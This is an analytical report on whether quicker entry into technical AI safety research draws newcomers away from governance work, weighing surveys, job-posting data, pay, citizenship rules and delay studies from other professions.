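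The programmes people come across seem to influence their career choices a great deal. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, asked several hundred people working in the field how they had chosen their careers. More than 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project, such as a course or fellowship, among the biggest influences. 80,000 Hours, which reports the result, doesn't say how many of those projects led people towards research and how many towards governance. The survey also left out people who tried to enter the field and gave up.

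Successif and Probably Good could also provide evidence, since they help experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety and have real alternatives. At the first meeting, they could record which jobs each client is considering, then ask a year later which one the client took and whether the start date affected the decision. Even a few hundred such records would be better evidence about diversion from governance work than any adviser's general impression.

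### Clay's argument about research programmes

Clay, who collected the LinkedIn profiles of former fellows, argued in a 2025 essay that AI safety has built its training around researchers and is short of other people as a result. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most full-time fellowships train researchers.
2. Those fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, so the people who get in are both very good at research and keen to do it. They tend to stay in AI safety, and so make up much of the pool from which employers fill every other kind of job.
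3. Newcomers see these programmes and take them for the normal way in, or the only one. Thousands of people apply each year, while very few write to organisations to offer other kinds of work.
4. Employers then favour graduates of the programmes, even for jobs that involve no research.

To illustrate the second step, Clay imagines someone who is better at research than 94% of applicants. That person misses the cut for a programme that takes the top 5%, but might be better at government work or advocacy than 99% of people. Those working in AI safety may never find out, because they tested only research ability.

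For the fourth step, Clay compares two applicants for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and then a research manager. The other has an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would see the first as more committed to the cause, even if the second had given up evenings and weekends for it.

In this account, research programmes attract people because they are visible and approved of. None of the four steps depends on research being quicker to enter than governance. Clay writes that the programmes make research look like the path of least resistance, but adds that it probably isn't for most people because the competition is so strong.

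A funder could test Clay's explanation against the one about speed by opening ten well-known fellowships for future legislative staff, each with a year's wait between application and first day. If Clay is right, many people who would have applied for research would apply for these instead, whereas most would still choose research if speed is what matters. ML4Good, which runs training courses, has already taken a small step in this direction by creating a governance version for people who don't want to be researchers.

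Clay's essay, like Clay's count of fellowships, compares research with all other work, while the claim about diversion compares safety research with governance work. The people the essay describes as missing are therefore advocates, managers, founders and officials, not policy researchers. The essay could be right about all of them even if governance had its fair share of researchers.

The evidence behind the essay is modest. Clay spent about 30 hours on the research, spoke to several people in the field, and claimed medium confidence in most of the steps and less in the one about filtering. Clay had also spent six months unsuccessfully applying to fellowships after finishing a selective programme for school students, which is a single first-hand example of how a newcomer can come to see fellowships as the next stage.

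### What people who hire said in reply

A commenter on the essay who had done a lot of hiring objected that quite a lot of effort already goes into training people in policy expertise. The commenter said the skill that lacks a training pipeline is leadership and strategy, mostly because nobody knows how to teach it well.

The commenter also disputed that low status keeps people out of policy. They ranked strategy as probably the highest-status work in AI safety, policy expertise as fairly high, and management and communications as lower. If that ranking is right, low status could help explain a shortage of managers but not of policy experts. This only partly contradicts the complaint in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, because that essay was about advocates.

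The commenter would hire the former researcher over Clay's other imaginary applicant, because the commenter had trained technical people to be adequate managers but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and said that all the non-technical people they had taught mathematics at an effective altruist organisation dropped out.

This is a good argument about managers of technical teams, but it doesn't carry over easily to governance. The head of an interpretability group needs to judge which experiments are worth doing, while a Senate committee staffer mostly needs to know how the committee works and whom to call. It is far from obvious that a researcher learns this more easily than a lawyer learns the basics of AI.

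On the fourth step, the commenter doubted that employers care so much about signs of commitment, and had hired at least four people who looked less committed than either of Clay's applicants. But the commenter conceded that two or three of those four might well have been passed over if the person reading their CVs hadn't recognised what made them stand out. Since employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like, this supports a weaker version of Clay's point, that former fellows have an advantage because employers can recognise the achievements on their CVs.

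### What employers say they lack

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviews covered AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, funders and government bodies. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote up the general impressions without counting how many people made each point. Most of the interviews were about technical work. The governance findings come from a smaller group, whose size MATS Research doesn't give.

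The main gap in governance was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. They considered these placements far more valuable than policy projects that fellows complete alone.

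This complaint doesn't fit well with the idea that research keeps technical people away from governance. Employers could only have found these candidates lacking if the candidates had shown an interest in governance jobs. The obstacle for them came later, when employers asked for experience that a research fellowship doesn't provide.

Employers made a milder form of the same complaint two years earlier, when some of the people interviewed for *Some talent needs in AI governance* said junior researchers tended to know too little about how policymaking works in practice. Experience in or near the relevant institution was very helpful for research on policy proposals, but not strictly necessary.

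Clay cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for. Zurek discusses what appears to be the same survey, from 2024, and points out that it covered the whole of effective altruism, so the results may not hold for AI safety. The sample was also small, and the survey measured which skills leaders value rather than which jobs they have failed to fill.

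An older survey by Justen, Base and Li dealt with AI safety alone. They sent questions to 54 experts in 2023 and received 19 replies. The 11 respondents who worked on governance most wanted outreach to information security experts, followed by current policymakers. They ranked promising PhD students in machine learning equal third with graduate students in policy, though with so few respondents, one or two answers could have changed the order. Technical respondents also put current policymakers in their top four.

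Job advertisements provide a larger sample. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed AI safety and security jobs posted on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each job had tags for the main skills it required, and many had more than one tag.

| Type of job | Postings | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | 43% | 24% |
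| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 30% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% |
| Public institutions except the UK AI Security Institute | 171 | 40% | 75% |
| Leadership jobs of all types | 349 | 9% | 34% |

The UK AI Security Institute posted more than half of the public-sector jobs and does a lot of technical work. Of the other public-sector jobs, three-quarters called for policy skills.

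Of the 890 postings with a policy tag, 414 also had a research tag. Another 1,157 postings had a research tag but no policy tag, or about 1.3 for every policy posting. Fellowships probably train four or five people in technical research for each one in governance, so training seems to lean towards research much more heavily than vacancies do.

The comparison is rough. One posting can be for several jobs, employers fill many jobs without advertising them, and 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good. Zurek expects senior jobs to be especially underrepresented. The postings also don't record how long each job stayed open, so they measure demand for workers but not how hard the jobs were to fill.

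### Does a shortage of experienced staff mean that newcomers were diverted?

An employer who wants someone with eight years of government experience in 2026 needs a person who started in 2018. Only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if all of them would otherwise have become congressional staffers, the government, which employs millions, would have lost only a few dozen people to research.

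The shortage more likely arose because demand grew faster than the number of people with relevant experience. Before 2023, few employers needed someone who understood both AI risk and how a Senate committee works, so few people had a reason to learn both. The shortage would exist even if people had always been able to enter research and governance equally quickly.

Technical employers also lack experienced people. The main finding of the MATS Research interviews was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, even though the field's fellowships attract thousands of applicants. A shortage of experienced people in governance therefore doesn't prove that technical research is drawing newcomers away.

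Diversion could still have contributed to a shortage of people with two or three years' experience, because technical fellowships were already growing in 2023. If diversion is happening now, most of the harm is still to come. A graduate who chooses MATS over a congressional office in 2026 would otherwise have had eight years' governance experience in 2034, so employers can't observe that loss yet.

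A governance employer knows which candidates turned down its offers, and could ask them where they went and when the other job started. If many had accepted research jobs that started months before the governance job would have, and said they would otherwise have taken the governance job, that would be direct evidence that research draws people away from governance. If most had gone to law firms or stayed in their current jobs, research would be a minor competitor.

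### Whom advisers meet and who funds them

Advisers see an unusual selection of people. Readers of 80,000 Hours mostly care about AI risk already, and those who ask for personal advice are presumably undecided. Faster entry into research is more likely to sway them than someone with settled plans, so an adviser could easily overestimate its effect on newcomers in general. Advisers are also biased towards underestimating the effect, because the claim is about people who quickly accept the first research fellowship they are offered, and those people have little need of an adviser.

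MATS Research spoke to employers to learn how programmes such as MATS could prepare people better. Those conversations are a good source on what former fellows lack, but MATS Research had no reason to ask about people who never considered a fellowship.

Several of these sources also share a funder. 80,000 Hours discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and MATS Research thanks Coefficient Giving for its support. Coefficient Giving pays for both technical and governance work, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating or denying diversion from governance work. But its staff and the people it funds talk to each other, so when they agree that the field needs more policy experts, they may be repeating one shared opinion.

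Horizon runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website with more than 100 guides to working in US policy. Horizon also recruits people for government placements, so it has a direct interest in making policy careers attractive and a reason to play down long waits. 80,000 Hours also wants more people in governance, so its warnings about slow entry and a long path to influence are more credible than its reassurance that newcomers overestimate how long it takes.

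## Does waiting time change career choices in other professions?

No AI safety programme seems to have published what its applicants did when it made them wait longer. Other professions offer better evidence because entry slowed for some people but not for others, and researchers measured the effects. Delay could reduce the number or quality of recruits in three ways: fewer people apply, applicants drop out while they wait, or the strongest applicants leave first because they have other offers.

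### Do fewer people apply?

The best evidence comes from American accountancy. Certified public accountants, who can audit public companies, once needed 120 semester hours of college study, which usually took four years. From 1983, one state after another raised the requirement to 150 hours, in effect adding a fifth year. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) compares universities in states that had the rule with those in states that didn't yet have it, between 1984 and 2004.

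The rule cut the number of people taking the licensing exam for the first time by about 15%. That number had jumped 21% in the year before the rule took effect, as students hurried to qualify under the old requirement. But the drop lasted up to three years, so the rush alone probably doesn't explain it.

Besides waiting longer, students had to pay for the extra courses and often gave up a year's salary, so the 15% probably overstates the effect of waiting alone. A Horizon fellow, by contrast, can keep an existing job until the placement starts.

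Rosett (2025), in *Exporting CPAs*, followed the 50 states and Washington, D.C. from 1990 to 2019. In the first full year under the rule, a state had about 35% fewer candidates than three years before it. The number taking the exam in the state also fell relative to the number who had studied there, which suggests that some students went to states without the rule. Both effects shrank as more states adopted the rule, and Rosett could detect neither in the last years.

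The accounting case is the closest parallel to diversion, because some people took a quicker route when one was available. The rule seems to have deterred far fewer people once the quicker routes were gone. If newcomers to AI safety behave similarly, slow entry into governance would mainly affect those who see technical research as a good substitute. But the accounting students only had to cross a state border to get much the same licence. Someone who wants to work for a Senate committee would need different skills to do interpretability research, and might not enjoy it.

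Rosett's results are less secure than Barrios's. Candidate numbers in the states being compared didn't always follow similar trends before the rule, and few states remained without the rule in the final years. Earlier estimates of the fall in candidates, which Rosett reviews, range from about 11% to about 60%. The rule clearly reduced the number of candidates, but the exact size of the reduction is unknown.

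In medicine, longer training doesn't always put people off. American family doctors normally spend three years in residency, the paid training that follows medical school. *A Comparison of Residency Applications and Match Performance in 3-Year vs 4-Year* (Eiff, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) compared six programmes that offered a fourth year with seven similar three-year programmes from 2012 to 2018. It found no difference in the number of applicants or the share of places filled. Residents in the longer programmes mostly said they wanted more flexibility or additional skills.

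The study may have missed a small effect. All 13 programmes were unusually popular, and two of the six longer ones made the fourth year optional. Students also apply so widely (to 33 family medicine programmes each, on average, by 2017) that one application is weak evidence of what they prefer. The two groups did differ in how far down their lists of preferred candidates they had to go to fill their places. The shorter programmes went further in the first three years, and the longer programmes went further in the last four.

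Other medical evidence, however, suggests that shorter training does attract more people. *The Landscape of Geriatric Fellow Scholarly Activity Participation* reports that cutting the US fellowship in geriatrics to one year brought in more applicants and filled more places, but it doesn't give the size of the increase. *Policy challenges for the pediatric rheumatology workforce* cites a 2007 survey of 755 doctors training in children's specialties, 52% of whom would have chosen a two-year fellowship over the existing three-year one. But 64% would not have shortened the general training that came before it, perhaps because doctors mind extra time less when they think it is useful.

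These studies concern the length of training, which differs from waiting because residents treat patients and earn a salary from the first day. Mandeville, Ulaya and colleagues (2016), in *The use of specialty training to retain doctors in Malawi*, studied waiting itself. They gave 140 junior doctors 16 choices between imaginary public-sector jobs. Each job guaranteed a place in specialist training after one, two, three or five years. The jobs also varied in pay, location, specialty and where the training would happen, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wait from the effects of these other differences.

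The doctors preferred shorter waits, but they had very strong views about the specialty. Most would have wanted more than six times their monthly salary to accept training in ophthalmology, an unpopular field. If newcomers to AI safety feel as strongly about the kind of work, a difference of a few months in the wait would change few of their choices.

People may be more patient in a hypothetical choice than in a real one, because they don't actually have to wait. Even so, the method would suit AI safety well. Someone could show newcomers pairs of hypothetical research and governance jobs with different start dates, pay and chances of acceptance, ask which they would choose, and estimate how much the start date affects their choices.

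### Do applicants drop out while they wait?

Police recruitment is slow and involves a lot of paperwork. *Thick Red Tape and the Thin Blue Line* (Linos and Riesch, 2020) examines how much the paperwork matters, using four years of Los Angeles Police Department records and a field experiment there. The Behavioural Insights Team describes an early version of the results. The biggest loss, 35% of people, came when candidates had to complete a long personal history form before their background check. A clearer email and a short text reminder raised the number who submitted the form by 15%, and the number who did so within two weeks by nearly 40%.

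The reminder worked because some applicants had put off the form or found the instructions confusing. They hadn't necessarily left for a better job, and the reminder didn't make the police hire anyone faster. A government office that loses applicants to its paperwork could easily blame a long wait or competition from AI safety research, when a text message would have kept some of them.

Teacher hiring gives a more direct test of the effect of waiting. In *Missed Opportunities*, Levin and Quinn (2003) studied four urban US school districts that made many of their offers in July and August, after neighbouring districts had done most of their hiring. They tracked which applicants withdrew and asked some of them why.

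| District | Applicants who withdrew | Withdrawers who blamed lateness | Withdrawers who blamed salary | People asked about lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 58% | 66% | 24% | 94 |
| Southwestern | 35% | 69% | 2% | 54 |
| Midwestern 1 | 31% | 57% | 17% | 58 |
| Midwestern 2 | – | 50% | 13% | 24 |

The withdrawal rates cover only people who had already passed an initial screening or accepted a provisional offer. In the Southwestern district, candidates for shortage subjects waited almost three months from application to contract. Even a wait of that length, which is shorter than the wait for MATS, can lose people who can get a firm offer elsewhere.

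Levin and Quinn also asked people who had left the Eastern and first Midwestern districts whether they would have accepted the district's offer if it had arrived at the same time as the other one. This is almost exactly the question needed to identify diversion. Of the 102 who answered, close to half said they definitely or probably would have. That share is smaller than the 66% and 57% who blamed lateness, partly because those figures include people who called the timeline only "somewhat" important. Asking people whether delay mattered can exaggerate how often it changed their decision.

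Staff of The New Teacher Project, which helps districts recruit teachers and was campaigning for earlier hiring, wrote the study. The surveys were also small. But the districts' own records show the withdrawals, and so many applicants are unlikely to have invented the same complaint.

Most of the people who withdrew still became teachers, but in districts that hired sooner. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a candidate who gives up on a job in a Senate office and joins a think tank. Government loses that candidate, but they still do governance work. The study can't show how many would have changed profession.

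An employer with many applicants can still fail to fill its jobs. The Eastern district received 4,000 applications for fewer than 200 jobs but began the school year with 15 vacancies. Some governance fellowships also have many applicants and unfilled places, so it would be worth checking how many candidates withdrew before concluding that the applicants were too weak.

The 35% who withdrew in the Southwestern district had already accepted offers that were conditional on a school placement. Horizon fellows also accept their offers before they have a host organisation. Their offers may be much firmer, but counting the fellows who withdraw before summer would show whether Horizon loses people this way.

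### Do the strongest leave first?

In the Eastern district, the applicants who withdrew had better records than those the district eventually hired. Their average university grade was 3.21, compared with 2.96, and they were 40% more likely to have a degree in the subject they wanted to teach. Levin and Quinn say strong candidates withdrew because they had other offers.

National data don't show the same pattern. Engel's *Time-Out on Timing* (2009) compared US teachers hired at different times within the same labour markets in 1999–2000. Urban districts and those in poorer areas made over half their hires late, but late hires were no less likely than earlier hires to be certified, hold a master's degree or have attended a selective university.

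Qualifications are a crude measure of how well someone teaches, but *The productivity costs of inefficient hiring practices* (Papay and Kraft, 2016) looked at pupils' results. It found that hiring a teacher after the school year had begun lowered achievement slightly, by 0.042 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.026 in reading. Some of the loss came from disruption in the first year, but late-hired mathematics teachers, unlike late-hired reading teachers, remained less effective afterwards. This may be because mathematics teachers have more alternatives outside teaching.

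One large urban district tried hiring promising applicants earlier. West, Lavery and Keo (2017), in *Do Early-Offers Equal Better Teachers?*, found that these teachers did better than other new teachers on every measure the district used, although most differences weren't statistically significant in the first year. The district had picked them because they looked promising, so they might have done just as well if hired in August.

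Among accounting candidates, Barrios found that the extra year reduced the number who passed all four parts of the exam in one sitting by 10% and the number who failed all four by 14%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This looks most like the version of the earlier hiring example in which a random third of applicants leave and the profession loses some of its best people, but no larger a share of them than of anyone else.

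These studies only weakly support the idea that delay drives away the strongest candidates first. In AI governance, the people with the most alternatives are probably those with strong technical skills, who could also work at an AI company. Employers would miss them, but they say they most lack people with experience inside government, few of whom could move into technical research quickly.

### Would people in AI safety wait longer?

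People who choose a career for moral reasons may tolerate more delay than people who mainly need a job, but the teachers' experience is a reason not to rely on this. Four out of five people who withdrew from the Eastern and first Midwestern districts wanted those districts to consider them again, and one said of the job they gave up that "this was the one that I wanted". They withdrew because waiting until late August meant risking having no job in September. Savings, or an employer who will keep someone on until the new job starts, may matter as much as commitment.

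Moral reasons can also make switching easier. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI, and has no particular attachment to government, can pursue that aim in either field. For those with the skills, technical research is a close substitute, as another state was for the accounting students. Someone who has wanted to work in Congress since school is more likely to wait.

The other important difference is how soon people expect advanced AI. A doctor who waits an extra five months loses about 1% of a 35-year career. Suppose someone thinks only the next 24 months matter, and can start research in four months or a government job in nine. They would get 20 months of useful work in research and 15 in government, so they would have to do a third more good per month in government to make up for the later start. If they thought the next ten years mattered, they would have to do only about 5% more.

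Short timelines therefore give people in AI safety, unlike doctors and police recruits, a reason to avoid slow entry. But many people who choose careers this way think one path could do several times as much good as another, so a difference of a third isn't large by their standards. Someone who thought government work was twice as valuable would still choose it with only 24 months left. The five months would change the choice only for people who thought the two jobs were nearly equal in value.

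The example unrealistically assumes that both jobs are equally useful from the first day to the last. The long time it takes to gain influence in government could deter someone with short timelines far more than the wait to start the job. A new researcher may also take a year or more to produce anything that an AI company uses. Short timelines can even be a reason to choose governance, if the person expects lawmakers to settle the main rules on AI within those two years.

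## What else could keep people out of governance work?

A longer wait can change someone's choice only if the slower job was open to them and about as attractive as the quicker one. For many newcomers, a government job doesn't meet both conditions, however soon it could start. They may lack the required citizenship, want a higher salary or live too far away, or there may be no vacancy. Some also believe they would be bad at the work.

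### Degrees

University groups introduce many students to AI safety. Their organisers usually study computer science or a related subject, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and they tend to recruit people like themselves. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an account of running one group, reports that emailing students by degree level and subject was the most worthwhile outreach. For organisers with little time, *AI Safety University Groups* suggests advertising an online course to computer science students, which might take only a couple of hours.

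A group that chooses organisers from its own programme can keep attracting students from the same subjects. The group described in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* asks promising people who finish its introductory programme to become organisers, and offers them technical training and research projects as the next step. Even if Senate committees hired quickly, computing students would still end up emailing other computing students, and a law student on the same campus might never hear of the group.

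Programmes publish little about what their applicants studied, so it is unclear how many newcomers have computing degrees. MATS, for example, breaks down its applicants by level of education but not by subject. A computing background also doesn't commit anyone to research. Georgia Tech reports that its student group, which a third-year computer science student co-directs, has alumni at RAND and Horizon as well as at Anthropic.

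People's degrees limit their entry into research much more than their entry into governance work. Anthropic requires its research fellows to program fluently in Python, whereas IAPS and GovAI accept people from almost any field. A computing graduate can therefore apply to both kinds of programme.

So people's degrees are only partly a rival explanation to faster entry. Many people would choose research because of their degree, however long it took to start. But a field that recruits mostly computing students also has more people whom a faster start could draw away from governance.

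A university group could measure the effect of recruitment by inviting law and politics students as actively as computing students for a year. If more members then went into governance while waiting times to enter safety research stayed the same, the group's earlier choice of whom to invite had been keeping that number down.

### Pay

AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than Congress pays its staff. The gap is much less consistent at the start of a career:

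| Programme | Main work | Pay per week | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | Technical research | $3,850 | Benefits |
| Horizon, fellow, 2027 | Government and think-tank posts | $2,500 | $17,000 a year in place of benefits |
| MATS extension, 2026 | Mostly technical research | $1,770 | – |
| GovAI, Washington, 2027 | Policy research | $1,750 | Weekday lunches |
| IAPS, Washington, 2027 | Policy research | $1,750 | Weekday lunches, healthcare |
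| Horizon, junior fellow, 2027 | Think-tank posts | $1,500 | $17,000 a year in place of benefits |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Mostly technical research | $1,480 | Housing and meals |

The weekly figures convert each programme's salary or stipend, and the IAPS row is for a standard fellow.

Anthropic pays far more than the rest. The policy fellowships pay $270 a week more than MATS, but MATS's free housing probably makes up the difference. Someone with four years' experience would earn $130,000 a year at Horizon and about $92,000 on a MATS extension, so first-year pay alone would favor policy work in Washington.

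Later pay probably matters more. Over 40% of fellows in earlier rounds of Anthropic's fellowship received a full-time offer from the company, so newcomers who choose it may be thinking about the salary that could follow.

Some newcomers care little about pay in the short run. utilistrutil reports that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. But these people had already chosen MATS, and giving up a few months' income is much easier than accepting a lower salary for 20 years.

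Speed does affect pay in one way, because waiting for a job costs money. A new graduate who spends five months without work before starting a job that pays $78,000 a year loses $32,500. Horizon's part-time training reduces this problem for people who already have a job. According to the La Follette School, Horizon's Career Accelerator is meant for mid-career people who need financial support during a transition of 3 to 12 months. Faster hiring would remove the loss from waiting, but an AI company would still pay more five years later.

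Between its 2026 and 2027 rounds, Horizon raised pay but left the wait almost the same. Salaries rose 15% for fellows, from $113,000 to $130,000, and 4% for junior fellows, from $75,000 to $78,000. If low pay was keeping technical people away, their applications should have grown faster at the fellow level than at the junior level. To test this, Horizon would need to allow for the senior level it added in 2027, which probably attracted some people who would otherwise have applied as fellows.

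### Citizenship and experience rules

U.S. House offices may pay only citizens, permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, and a few other groups, such as some refugees who have declared that they intend to become citizens. The Senate has a similar rule, according to the Senate Employment Office.

Most federal jobs require applicants to be citizens or nationals, according to Go Government's *International Students, Permanent Residents, Undocumented Students*. (Nationals who aren't citizens come mainly from American Samoa.) A 2013 USAJOBS guide describes three rules that limit the hiring of non-citizens. An executive order reserves the competitive civil service, which covers jobs that agencies fill through open competition, for citizens and nationals. The yearly spending law stops agencies from paying people from many countries. Immigration law bars agencies from hiring anyone without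 permission to work.

Agencies can make exceptions. The Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* states that the library may hire a non-citizen if it finds no qualified citizen and the other legal conditions are met. The Department of Commerce, which now houses the government's AI testing centre, describes exceptions that need the Office of Personnel Management's approval in an old notice, *HR Bulletin FY07 071*. These exceptions might help a world expert on chip design, but they are unlikely to help a recent graduate, who competes with thousands of qualified citizens.

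Outside government, the rules differ from one programme to another:

| Route | Main work | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mostly technical research | All nationalities, with help to get a US exchange visa |
| ERA | Both fields | International applicants, with visa support |
| GovAI, London | Policy research | International applicants, with a three-month visa |
| IAPS, remote | Policy research | People in many countries |
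| GovAI and IAPS, Washington | Policy research | People with the right to work in the US |
| Anthropic Fellows | Technical research | People with the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada |
| Horizon | Government and think-tank posts | People with the right to work in the US |
| Congressional staff | Government posts | Citizens and a few groups of non-citizens |
| Most federal agency jobs | Government posts | Citizens and nationals |

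Non-citizens can get into policy research about as easily as technical research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* comes with visa sponsorship, for example, while Anthropic's technical fellowship doesn't. Only US government posts exclude nearly all non-citizens.

Horizon also restricts government placements by experience. According to Binghamton University, junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' full-time experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. So even a US citizen straight out of a bachelor's degree usually can't get into a Senate office through Horizon. They would have to apply to the office directly or gain experience first, and a few years of technical research might well count.

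A citizenship rule bars noncitizens from a job, while a clearance requirement excludes some people and can delay the rest. Hiring reform would not shorten the years it takes an immigrant to become a citizen, even if the immigrant might describe them as a slow route into government.

Roughly half of MATS fellows are international, so MATS could distinguish the effect of eligibility rules from the effect of faster entry into research. It could ask fellows who had wanted a US government job whether they were allowed to take one. If nearly all of them were non-citizens, eligibility rules would explain most of the loss to governance work. If many were citizens, faster entry would remain a possible explanation, along with pay and other factors.

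### Location

US policy jobs are mostly in Washington and EU ones in Brussels. Technical fellows often have to move too, usually to Berkeley or London, but MATS's main programme lasts only about three months, while Horizon fellows spend at least a year in Washington (six months for juniors). Someone whose partner works in Chicago might accept three months away but not a year, and so turn down Horizon however soon they could start.

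Technical research fellowships aren't always easier to do remotely than governance ones. MATS accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases, whereas IAPS lets people do most of its policy fellowship remotely after two weeks in Washington.

The IAPS fellowship would allow a clean test of the effect of location, because fellows in Washington, in London and at home all start on the same day. IAPS could ask its remote fellows whether they would have come if the whole programme had been in Washington. Location alone would have kept out those who say no.

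### Too few funded posts

An agency with one vacancy will hire one person, whether it takes a month or a year. If suitable applicants far outnumber posts, some will go into research however quickly employers decide.

Horizon's experience suggests that government offices and think tanks would take more people if someone else paid for them. Nearly all its fellows find a host, and most get more than one offer. But Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, so an office that offers a placement may have no money for a post of its own. Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, which is better evidence that paid posts exist, at least for carefully selected people with some experience.

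President Trump froze most US federal civilian hiring in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*, he replaced the freeze in October with an executive order that gave agencies further instructions for carrying out the Merit Hiring Plan, a reform of how they choose among applicants.

Because of the hiring freeze, we can't use the recent fall in average federal hiring times to test whether faster hiring brings in more people. If fewer AI specialists joined agencies in 2025, that is more likely because agencies had fewer jobs to offer. Any increase in 2027 may be because agencies have started recruiting again.

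Britain's AI Security Institute hires many people to do technical safety research. More government hiring can therefore increase the number of technical researchers, and a count of British government jobs would overstate the number of governance posts.

Neither government seems to publish how many AI policy posts it has, so nobody can tell how far the shortage of posts limits entry. A funder could find out by doubling the places on a programme like Horizon without changing its timetable. If equally good people filled the extra places, the shortage had been limiting entry. If the places stayed empty, speed, pay and eligibility would deserve a closer look.

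### Beliefs about who suits policy work

Some technical people rule out governance because they assume it takes political experience or unusual social skill. Many entry routes require neither. Horizon requires no policy experience and has placed engineers and data scientists. GovAI sets no specific requirements for its Washington fellowship and welcomes promising undergraduates.

Some governance work, such as designing tamper-proof monitoring of AI training, depends mainly on technical knowledge. Congressional offices need this knowledge too. A lawmaker deciding whether companies may publish their model files should know that others can then remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

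People who believe they're unsuited to governance work have some reason to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists the skills that governance jobs can call for, including building relationships across the political spectrum, navigating bureaucracy and tolerating frustrating processes. Most jobs don't need all of these skills, but employers often expect some practical experience of government, such as an internship. A shy engineer could be right to avoid lobbying but still be suited to a think tank that studies chips.

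Self-doubt, too, can keep people out of either field. Horizon warns applicants that good candidates often rule themselves out too quickly, and Anthropic gives much the same warning to people considering its technical fellowship. Self-doubt would explain why people choose research over governance only if it put technical people off policy more than off research. That seems plausible for someone who has spent four years writing code, but nobody has measured it.

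A mistaken belief about requirements can also look like a problem of speed. Suppose a programmer thinks a policy job requires two years in politics first. Governance then seems two years slower to enter than research, even though Horizon would consider an application now. Cutting Horizon's wait from nine months to four would make little difference, because the programmer would still expect to need two years in politics.

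A university could test this cheaply by emailing its computing students about a policy fellowship and telling a random half that applicants don't need political experience. Both groups would see the same dates and salary. If more students applied from the half that was told this, the belief that they needed political experience had been keeping people out.

### If government hired as quickly as MATS

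If new AI advisers could start work in the US government within four months of applying, the jobs would be open to people who couldn't wait longer and to people who feared that the most important decisions on AI would be made before they started. Most of the other obstacles would remain.

An invented example shows how these obstacles add up. Of 100 technical researchers who once considered working for the US government, 50 aren't eligible, another 15 wouldn't accept the salary, 10 wouldn't move to Washington and 5 think they would be bad at the work. The remaining 20 would take a government job if it started as soon as research did. If there are only 8 suitable vacancies, at most 8 of the 20 could get one, and fewer if other applicants are better.

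If a survey counted everyone who had considered government, the estimated loss would be 100 people. Counting only those who would have accepted a government job with an earlier start would reduce it to 20, and capping that at the number of vacancies would reduce it to 8. Only the last figure is close to the number of people diverted from government posts, because the other 92 people wouldn't have ended up in one anyway.

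### A computing graduate without US citizenship

US citizenship and work rules could also keep people out of governance work. Suppose a computing graduate in Nairobi wants to help a Senate committee write laws on AI, but isn't a US citizen or permanent resident and has no right to work in the US. The committee can't put the graduate on its payroll, and nearly all federal agencies would refuse for similar reasons. Horizon is also closed to the graduate, because its fellows must be eligible to work in the US, according to Rutgers' advertisement. MATS accepts all nationalities and helps with the visa, so the graduate applies there and starts four months later.

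A year later, a researcher asks the graduate in a survey why they chose research over government. The graduate answers that government hiring takes too long and that MATS started quickly. Both statements are true, and the researcher counts the graduate as diverted from governance work.

Speed was an advantage of MATS, but it didn't decide this graduate's choice. The Senate couldn't pay the graduate, so MATS was the only job available, and it still would have been if the Senate could hire in a week.

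Mistakes like this could distort the results badly. If 20 of 100 researchers said slow hiring had put them off the US government, and 10 of those 20 weren't eligible to work there, the survey would overstate the number diverted by at least a factor of two. It would also suggest the wrong remedy for those 10, since faster hiring wouldn't help them but more policy fellowships with visa sponsorship would.

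But if the graduate also had an offer from GovAI in London, which sponsors visas, and turned it down only because MATS started sooner, then faster entry did draw someone away from policy research. Researchers therefore have to ask survey respondents which governance jobs they could legally have taken before asking whether an earlier start would have changed their minds.
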